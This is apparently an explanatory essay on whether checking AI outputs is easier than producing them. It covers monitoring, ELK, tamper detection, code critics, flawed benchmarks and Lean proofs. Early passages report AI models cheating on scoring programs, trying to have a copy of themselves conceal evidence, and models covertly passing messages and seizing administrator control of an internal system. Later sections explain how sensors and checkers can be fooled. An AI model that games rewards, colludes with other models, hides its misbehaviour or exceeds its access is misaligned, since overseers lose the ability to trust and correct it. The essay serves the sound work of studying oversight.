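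Reviewers who saw only the results would have had a much harder job. A very fast program that returns correct answers looks like a success, much as the boat's score did. So these cases support showing people how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome, at least while its reasoning remains readable.

The openness of the cheating was, for METR, a reassuring sign. If OpenAI's monitoring catches this behaviour, it would probably also catch more worrying tendencies. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

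Using the monitors in training could make models more likely to hide their cheating. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they discourage cheating in general but also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggested repairing the exploited scoring program instead of punishing the model, and warned that a fall in detected cheating would require more careful checks.

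Even obvious misbehaviour goes unrecognized if nobody looks at it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI overview, describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for more than two months, using it to pass messages to each other and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the activity caused a crash in early July 2026. Once people knew about the behaviour, they easily recognized it as wrong. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clearer evidence that they use more sophisticated methods.

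### Searching past a fallible check

A check that works well on a weak system may fail on a stronger one. The earlier example of an optimizer that draws candidates at random shows why, once a checker is added. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker catches 99 percent of harmful candidates. One candidate in a million is then harmful and passes, the same as the rate of exploits in that example. Suppose also that these candidates outscore all the others, and that the optimizer returns the highest-scoring candidate that passes. If it draws N candidates, it returns a harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, which rises with N.

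| Candidates searched | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

A team that tests the weakest optimizer could easily conclude that its checker is good enough. If the team examines 300 of that optimizer's outputs with a slower, perfectly reliable method, it has a 74 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. But with the same checker, the strongest optimizer returns a harmful output almost every time.

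The checker is as accurate as before. It rejects about 990 of the roughly 1,000 harmful candidates among the ten million, but the optimizer then returns one of the ten or so that remain. The 99 percent rejection rate applies to harmful candidates in general, not to the ones the optimizer returns, which have all passed the check. To bring the risk back down to 0.1 percent, the checker could miss only one harmful candidate in a million, instead of one in 100.

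This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that harmful candidates that pass also score highest. If harm were unrelated to the score, the chance of returning a harmful candidate would stay at about one in a million, however many candidates the optimizer searched. In the boat example, a bad outcome did outscore ordinary good ones, and there is reason to expect more such cases when a score leaves out something people care about, though this isn't true of every objective.

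The result also requires that some harmful candidates can pass the check, so it does not apply to a sound check such as testing an assignment against a formula. The calculation assumes that the check stays the same during the search. If people repair the check after each failure, as the researchers did with the white lines, they may keep up with a slowly improving optimizer.

A second check that played no part in the search can help a great deal, as long as the team treats a rejection as a reason to stop using the system. If the team instead runs a new search after every rejection, the second check becomes part of the search.

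The least realistic assumption is that candidates are independent random draws. Training changes a system step by step toward higher reward, so it may reach an exploit in far fewer attempts than random sampling would, or never come near one. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. Still, an error rate measured on a weak optimizer's outputs does not apply to a strong optimizer's outputs when high-scoring exploits can pass the check and the strong optimizer is more likely to find them.

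In the programming experiments by Wen and colleagues, the false acceptance rate rose from about 30 percent before training to 48 percent afterwards, though flaws in the training may have enlarged the effect. A rate measured before training would therefore have been too low for the trained model. The researchers could measure the change because the benchmark's own tests had identified the wrong programs. A team supervising a superhuman system would need the false acceptance rate for that system's own outputs, which it can measure only if it has some other way to identify bad outputs.

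## The diamond in the vault and outcomes judged through sensors

People usually judge an outcome through an indirect source, such as a camera, a set of tests or a written account. If the system can affect that source, a bad outcome may look exactly like a good one. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object was a mild case, since a second camera would have exposed it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a system capable enough to defeat any sensors that people install.

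### A vault that an AI operates

Their thought experiment concerns a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI system to do it:

1. A prediction model receives the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions.
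3. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
4. The system searches through many series of actions for one whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

This is very close to the proposal that a strong system should display outcomes for people to check. People don't have to understand the actions, only look for a diamond on the pedestal in the camera footage. But some plans let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there. People who approve a plan based on that footage have verified that the diamond will appear to be there, which is easy, but not that it will be there.

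Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find actions that defeat all of them at once. Relying on sensors would also mean adding them to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

The prediction model probably contains the missing fact. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a complicated theft, the model has to represent the fake diamond or the altered camera in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report information that it uses to make predictions but that the predictions don't reveal. Checking a plan would be far easier than producing one if people could ask the model whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and rely on the answer. A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if they had no idea how the theft worked.

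### Two reporters with the same training record

To get such answers, developers could add a reporter, a part that reads the prediction model's internal calculations and answers questions. The obvious approach is to train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, including some with clumsy tampering, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder scenes.

Training could produce at least two different reporters. The direct translator finds the calculations that represent the diamond's location and translates them into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

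| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays, and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and people can tell | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and people can't tell | No | Yes |

Training can include only the situations in the first two rows, because nobody can correctly label those in the third. With 10,000 correctly labelled questions, both reporters therefore get a perfect score. If people mislabel ten of them because they missed some tampering, the direct translator loses ten points and the human simulator loses none. Developers could reduce this problem by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and by training another model to point out possible labelling mistakes, but even with perfect labels the two reporters would tie.

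Nobody knows which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the simple method would work, since translating what the model has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy for which they could describe a possible failure. Their counterexamples show only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, so one they rejected might still work in practice.

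### An operator who tries to fool the observers

One of their strategies is meant to break the tie with better labels. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool observers. The operator then supplies the labels, so training can include some cases that the observers get wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer looks for signs of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds none, and concludes that the diamond is safe. (An observer who checks three flaws at random finds the right one only 3 percent of the time.) The operator knows that the diamond is gone and labels the case that way. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, so training penalizes it.

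The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all 100 flaws. It detects the operator's trick whenever the prediction model does. When the model misses the trick, the direct translator is wrong too, so the two reporters again perform equally well. Later, the superhuman system finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. Even the most thorough person would see nothing suspicious in the plan, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

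AI assistants might teach people about transistors first. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough, even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly. Training a model to make good predictions may take much less computation than training one to explain those predictions in human terms. For instance, a future AlphaFold might predict a protein's shape with far less computation than any system would need to explain why the protein folds that way. The assistants might then never catch up with the prediction model.

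They also considered penalizing reporters for being complicated or slow, on the theory that simulating a person takes more work than looking up a fact. Penalizing slowness seemed more promising, but they could still describe cases where translating a very large model's calculations would be slower than simulating a person. Soon afterwards, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited new ideas and acknowledged that ARC had a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of. Christiano thought there was about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible at all.

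### Facts that nobody asks about

The report mentions a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania. The factory might be making tiny drones meant to kill everyone. Suppose the systems show people a film of the finished factory and a forecast for its first year. Both can be accurate even if the film leaves out an underground hall and something in the waste water starts causing cancer twenty years later. People wouldn't find either problem by studying the film and forecast more carefully.

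An honest reporter could reveal underground halls and the long-term effects of the waste water if somebody asked about them, but it would not help with a danger that nobody thought to ask about. This case is harder than the one with the exploding building, where anyone could see the harm by reading the plan. The judges might ask a broader question, such as whether they would regret building the factory, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect their methods to answer such questions. They limit themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer.

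Two of their examples show where this limit lies. Someone asks Bob for a random number and he replies "7", because tiny machines in his brain affected one of his neurons. A narrow reporter may attribute the answer to chance, since people have no better explanation for such choices. Someone then asks Bob for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris". The reporter must not say that Bob learned this at school, because that is people's ordinary explanation for such an answer and it is false. So an honest narrow reporter would expose a fake diamond but could fail to report a harm that works through something people have no concept of.

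### Judging only the next day

Christiano and colleagues have a reply, which is that people may not have to evaluate the distant future at all. They can judge whether they will be alive, fed and free to think over the next 24 hours, and leave harder questions to their later selves. In rough outline:

1. A person considers the versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow under different actions, asks the reporter what happened to each, and picks the one they would most trust to decide.
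2. The system predicts which later version that one would pick, and so on for many rounds.
3. The system takes the action that the last version in the chain would like best.

Late effects can count in this scheme, because people who fall ill in twenty years would object to the factory. The system would mostly have to keep people safe and preserve their options until they had worked out what they wanted, so it wouldn't need to predict their opinions in detail.

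The reply makes the questions easier, but it depends on an honest reporter as much as the vault case does. If the reporter is a human simulator, tomorrow's person may only look alive and fed. The suggestion that people need only judge a well-informed summary has the same problem, because a summary written by the system is just a longer answer from the reporter and can be as selective as a debater's true statements.

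Slow influence is a further difficulty, even with an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. The marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer seems fine the day after seeing it, and by the fifth year approves of the change.

The suggested protection is to compare this viewer with the people they might have become. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. If 999 of the advertisements would have left them thinking that a world full of paperclips is a waste, the system should go by what those 999 versions of the viewer think. This would not require anyone to understand the manipulation or even detect it.

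But taking the majority view can also go wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that many mixtures of air other than the one people need would slowly drive them mad, with no early symptoms. Across all the possible mixtures, the majority view would then come from people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would make an allowance for conditions close to those people are adapted to, but someone or something has to work out which conditions matter. The system would also have to describe what would have happened if it or others had acted differently, and the researchers are not sure that it could.

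Small errors may add up too. Ten years of daily choices is about 3,650 steps. If each step carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible wrong turn, the chance of avoiding all of them is under 3 percent. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. That reply is fair for ordinary drift but weaker when a capable system is searching for small pushes that nobody will notice. For that case, they rely on comparing possible selves, an approach they describe as a best guess that needs much more work.

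### Experiments on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, describes an experimental version of the vault problem. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. The researchers built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements and a true answer that the tampering detectors could not use in training.

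In one collection, each example is a short computer program in which a "vault" holds a diamond. One part of the program is meant to protect the diamond, and another part, the thief, is meant to steal it. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the thief removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and earlier commands have made the other two readings positive, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

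The training set had 5,000 programs simple enough to rule out tampering and 20,000 in which it could occur. Among the 20,000, all three measurements were positive in about 10,000, but the diamond was missing from about 2,000 of those, so trusting three positive measurements would have been wrong about one time in five. The researchers chose these proportions, so they don't indicate how often real systems would tamper.

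The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to extract the true answer from the models. The simplest approach, much like the first method for training a reporter, trained a detector on the easy examples and applied it to the hard ones. A more successful approach used cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed, so a detector can learn what such attempts look like inside the model, then check for the same signs when every measurement is positive.

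The table gives the models' scores for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the measurements were about | Prediction score | Detection of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a diamond is in the vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Whether an AI in a story made its target profit | 0.91 | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
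| Whether a text meets a condition | 0.75 | The best method beat the simple ones but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers |
| Whether a program is correct | 0.80 | No method beat the simple ones |

On the diamond task, Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close the four methods came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the story task, some detectors trained only on easy examples tended to rate faked successes above real ones. This is slight evidence that honest answers on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones, though it comes from a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and fewer than 4,000 training stories.

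The last row is closest to current practice. A function meant to add two numbers can pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 by doubling the first number. The models were poor at predicting the test results, so they may not have contained much knowledge to extract. Neither this collection nor the one about texts included failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence. This matters because a superhuman system's attempts might rarely fail.

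The experiments show that a detector can sometimes distinguish real successes from faked ones without access to the true answers. But the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, and no system was trying to avoid detection, as one trained against the detector might.

### Gliders and the reason for a reading

ARC has tried asking why the camera shows a diamond instead of whether it does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) aims to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where somebody tampers with the cameras. If researchers could explain why the model usually predicts footage of a diamond, they could check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If it doesn't, the plan is an anomaly, and people can reject it without knowing what is wrong.

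ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a simple case. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent, 100 times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B.

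The scientists train a model that predicts the readings well, and we can suppose it does so by simulating a grid with a random starting arrangement. In this simulation, the five cells of a glider appear at a given place with a probability of about 0.004 percent. If nothing gets in its way, the glider passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. Under this rough explanation, the paired readings should occur on about 0.004 percent of steps, or 40 times the rate for independent sensors. The scientists classify a new pair of readings by checking whether the five cells appeared in the simulation and had a clear path, so they can learn what caused the readings without having to trust them.

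Patterns other than gliders might produce the same readings. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the connection between A and B, and another pattern, called an acorn, accounts for the rest. The scientists accept any explanation that covers at least 99.9 percent of the connection, so they can accept one that mentions only gliders. That explanation doesn't cover a pair of readings caused by an acorn, so they flag the pair as possibly not caused by a glider. The same method should flag a fake diamond.

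The detector might also flag a real diamond that an unfamiliar plan has protected. A glider gun, which is a pattern that keeps sending out gliders, produces real ones, but they don't come from the random starting arrangement, so the explanation doesn't cover them and the scientists flag them too. People using such a detector could therefore lose a superhuman system's best plans, as they would if they insisted on transparent ones. ARC considered this a serious problem and suggested looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, but was not sure this would work. It also had to find a way to stop the method from flagging everything, because any new case has some rare feature that an explanation could exclude.

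The glider example is a thought experiment. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC writes that nobody has turned the general method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the method off while it tries to explain why models perform well.

ARC's main work in 2026 is on estimating how a model behaves from its internal structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Winer gives the example of estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Ordinary sampling would estimate a 4 percent excess of even cases across all the numbers. ARC would instead assume that the unchecked numbers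 split evenly unless there is a reason they shouldn't, and so estimate a total excess of 40 in about a billion.

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action in a similar way, even if no test has produced one. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But the guarantee is for networks with random weights, and the algorithm would need to account for the structure that a trained network has learned. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for about a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the whole programme.

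Estimating how often a model will do harm would also require a definition of harm. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's plan. The definition would have to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that make the user think it is better.

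## Code and mathematical proofs with mechanical checkers

Programmers and mathematicians can often write down exactly what they want, and a computer can then do much of the checking. Researchers have no such formal definition of harm. Code and proofs should therefore be the work most likely to support the adversarial and universal readings of the claim that verification is easier than generation.

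In 2025, Wei listed five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict matches the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions, not just to pass or fail them.

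AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeated guessing and checking, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. An essay is much harder to check, since confirming every fact in it can take longer than writing it.

A team can observe most of these properties directly, for instance by timing the check. To measure noise, however, the team needs another way to know which solutions are really good. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so its noise depends on which inputs someone chose and on whether a search selected the program for passing them.

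### Finding a flaw and confirming a report of one

Software security was the main example in the 2022 exchange between Christiano and Wentworth that began with halting programs. Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, because a defender has to check every place an attacker could have hidden one. But like Leike, he thought it was quite easy in practice to confirm a correct report of a flaw, so AI critics could search for them.

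A critic that points out flaws could save a reviewer a great deal of time. Suppose a program of 100,000 lines contains a flaw, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading the whole program takes 500 hours, and the reviewer may still miss the flaw. If a critic names the faulty line and an input that triggers the flaw, the reviewer might need an hour to confirm it.

A reviewer can check a claim that software is vulnerable without following the critic's reasoning. In Christiano's example, Alice claims that a system is vulnerable, and her listener can't tell whether her argument is right. She can prove the system is vulnerable by breaking into it. The listener doesn't have to trust Alice once the attack succeeds, which makes claims about software much easier to check than most kinds of argument.

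Wentworth's side replied that people would usually fail to notice flaws they couldn't confirm, so the absence of such flaws from the record is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose a critic correctly reports 20 flaws, and people confirm 15 and dismiss the other five as false alarms. Their records would list 15 real flaws, and would list the same 15 if people had dismissed 50 other real flaws instead of five.

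Christiano answered that researchers can count the flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how quickly the numbers fall. They can also ask people to try to construct flaws that are hard to confirm. He had looked at some results from a contest in deliberately deceptive programming, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. This is reasonable evidence about tricks that people invent. But as he acknowledged, the dispute is about what a slightly superhuman AI could find, and contests between people can't settle that.

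The two sides also disagreed about what jury trials show. Wentworth's side took their unreliability as a sign that ordinary jurors can't see a hole in one lawyer's case even after another lawyer exposes it. Another participant suggested that jurors may instead misunderstand the legal standard or decide to ignore it. Trials are a poor comparison for software because a reviewer can test a program by running it, and jurors have no similar way to test an account of a crime.

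Even if people could confirm every correct report of a flaw, they still wouldn't know whether any flaws remained. Running an attack therefore fully checks an attacker's work, because an attacker needs only one flaw, but only partly checks a defender's. Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, argues that this difference determines where AI agents work in security more than the models' ability does.

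### Trials with planted flaws

To test whether critics help, researchers need cases in which they know the flaws but the reviewers don't. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a method that he credits to William Saunders. Researchers take a real answer from a model and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each reviewer only one version, chosen at random, and compare how often reviewers find the flaw with and without an AI assistant.

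Saunders and colleagues had tested AI critics on summaries of texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Reviewers who saw a model's critiques found more flaws in model-written summaries, ordinary human-written summaries, and summaries that people had written to mislead. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. The researchers also found signs that even large models may have knowledge of problems that their critiques leave out.

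In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into programs that a model had written and describe each bug as a code reviewer would, then trained a critic model on these examples. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports, which fits the idea that people are better at confirming flaws than at finding them.

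Planted flaws can also help a defender roughly estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose a team plants 50 flaws and its critic finds 45 of them, along with 18 real flaws. If the critic also finds 90 percent of the real flaws, the program originally had about 20, so about two remain. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A member of Leike's audience raised the related problem that a critic may learn to recognize signs of editing instead of the flaw itself. And if an AI system wrote the program and hid a flaw on purpose, the planted flaws may be far easier to find than the hidden one.

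In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source software containing planted vulnerabilities. The systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Competitors had to demonstrate what they found. They could submit an input that triggered the flaw, which let the organizers confirm the finding by running the program.

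Critics can also check each other. One participant in a forum discussion of website security described a researcher who has an AI agent write a vulnerability report on each file of a program, then has the agent verify in a new run that the flaw is exploitable. The reported success rate was almost 100 percent, though another participant called the method new and relatively unproven. A high rate would mean that the reports that passed the second run are correct, but it would provide little information about the flaws that both runs missed.

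Reviewers spend a lot of time per real flaw when most reports are wrong. SRLabs, a security firm, describes automated systems that produce plausible reports with little effort and leave the software's maintainers to validate them. If one report in 20 is correct and each takes an hour to assess, reviewers spend 20 hours per real flaw. Christiano's argument concerns correct reports, so it doesn't cover the time spent on wrong ones. Reviewers can reduce that time by accepting only reports with a working demonstration, but they will then ignore real flaws that the critic can't demonstrate.

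Some demonstrations are themselves hard to check. Leike described a case where proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test program. That program may also contain bugs, so a second assistant has to look for them, and perhaps a third has to check the second. He expected that developers would quite quickly find it hard to know when to trust the assistant. In the recent debate experiment, a critic invented quotations and a weak judge often believed them, which suggests that a judge can misplace its trust even when it has the source text available.

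### Tests that rejected correct answers

AI developers have relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each, a model must fix a real fault reported in an open-source program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

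These 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems for their high failure rate and didn't audit the rest in the same way. Selecting for failures helps find tests that are too strict, but it would miss most tests that are too lenient, because those let wrong solutions pass. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would inflate their scores. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In another 2026 audit, it found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark.

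Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems. A computer can instantly compare submitted answers with an answer key, but people had to write the problems and work out the answers. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, released a corrected version after errors had affected 42 percent of the problems.

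Errors in an answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong. If a model gets half the problems right, only about 5 percent of the answers the checker rejects are correct. If the model gets 99 percent right, about 83 percent of the rejected answers are correct. Most of a superhuman system's disagreements with the key would be cases where the key was wrong, but a team with no other way to check would have trouble telling those cases from real failures.

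Experts recognized the faulty tests when they audited them, but the main clue was that capable models kept failing the same problems. A test that wrongly accepted an exploit would not have produced that clue.

### Reviewing code when nobody has written a full specification

Most software has to pass human review as well as tests. A developer submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and colleagues decide whether to accept it. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues reports on review at a firm where the number of pull requests had doubled. If a firm's reviewers used to spend 30 minutes on each request and keep the same hours, a doubling leaves them 15. The relative reading of the slogan can still hold, because checking a change may take less time than writing it once did. But the absolute reading can fail, because AI has made code quick to write and the firm has no more reviewers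 than before.

Reviewers also need to know what the code is for. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a post on the security firm's blog, gives the example of asking a language model to "fix the authentication bug". The request doesn't specify which system the person means or what would count as fixed. Even a request to add error handling to a function could mean catching errors, validating inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log. A test can check whether the program does one of these things, but somebody has to decide which one the test should require.

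SRLabs expects the most dangerous errors to be in code that decides who may do what, such as code for logging in, approving a payment or setting a customer's limits. This code can run without crashing and still let the wrong person approve a payment, so an automated attack can't demonstrate the mistake unless somebody has written down who is supposed to have permission.

In formal verification, a programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program has to do, and then proves that the program meets it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. To rule this out, the specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Most people would spot this omission,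 but the specification of a banking system might run to thousands of lines, where a similar omission would be harder to spot.

The commenter who gave the refrigerator example also discussed a person who pays a contractor to write part of an app. Formal tools could in principle show that the contractor's code does what the customer wants and has no security holes, but the commenter thought that expressing the customer's wishes formally would in practice take at least as much work as writing the code. AI could help write the specification, but then somebody has to check the specification too. This is still progress if the specification is much shorter than the program, since people have less to read.

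### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core, the kernel, is a fairly small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly, an invalid proof won't pass, no matter who wrote it, how long they searched for it or whether they wanted to deceive anyone.

Lean can also check proofs of universal claims, which examples alone can't establish. A proof that a statement holds for every whole number is finite, so Lean can check it without trying the numbers one by one. But somebody has to find the proof first, and one may not exist.

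People still have to check that a proof is complete and that its formal statement matches what its authors meant. The second task is harder. Completeness needs checking because Lean has a command called "sorry" that lets authors leave a gap and continue as if they had filled it, and authors can also add their own axioms. A proof counts as complete only if it uses neither "sorry" nor any unapproved axiom, and a computer can check this too.

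A statement in Lean can differ in meaning from the ordinary mathematical statement it resembles. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because they include no negative numbers. "Some natural number other than 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0" is therefore provable in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. An experienced user knows this convention and would notice the problem. But such differences can occur in many more places when a statement relies on hundreds of new definitions, and a system that had to submit some proof could look for one.

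The proof checker Lean could also check a formal proof that an objective permits no catastrophe. If someone defined a set of catastrophic outcomes and described the world accurately enough, Lean could confirm that no outcome in the set scores above a given level. People would then have to judge whether the set included every catastrophe and whether the description was accurate. They could at least examine the set and the description without following the proof, which might be far too long to read.

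### A verified theorem and a different written proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was that solutions can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Checking, including formalization, therefore took about a fifth as long as finding the solution.

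NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its dense 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. That may not matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone deciding whether to let a system act on its reasoning would usually want to understand that reasoning too.

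The written proof and the Lean proof also differed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a simpler example of how this can happen. They take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They then give a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the assertion that neither factor can be negative. At x = 0, the false factorization gives −1 instead of 1.

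The researchers gave this false proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, and Lean rightly accepted it. But somebody who heard only that the proof had passed would probably have thought that the original written argument was right. A system can cause this misunderstanding without intending to deceive, simply by fixing whatever keeps Lean from accepting the proof.

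One lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives, which measure how quickly the function changes. The written version assumes limits on m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result assumes limits on m + 5. This extra assumption makes the Lean result weaker, so it doesn't confirm the lemma as written. Bastounis and colleagues also found an estimate of pressure for which the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

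The theorem probably holds. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The researchers used GPT-6 Astra as a critic to help with the comparison. They told it that they were concerned about the lemma and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under three and a half minutes, it identified the extra derivative and the lines of code containing it. The researchers could confirm this by comparing the two statements, which is the division of labour that Christiano had in mind. They had already picked out the lemma, though, so the example doesn't show that a critic would have found every discrepancy in 166 pages.

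Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because a computer would have to resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. This argument concerns the worst case, so people and AI systems may still translate most ordinary papers well. The mismatches they found in a real paper are stronger evidence that translation needs checking in practice.

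### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI provided Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

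For results formalized in Lean, people can concentrate on the formal statements, though they still have to compare the Lean code with the manuscript if they want to rely on the written argument. For unformalized results, they have to check every step that the conclusion depends on. OpenAI said that some of these unformalized results could contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of all the results came out without full verification.

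Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three a day after their release. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, therefore had problems.

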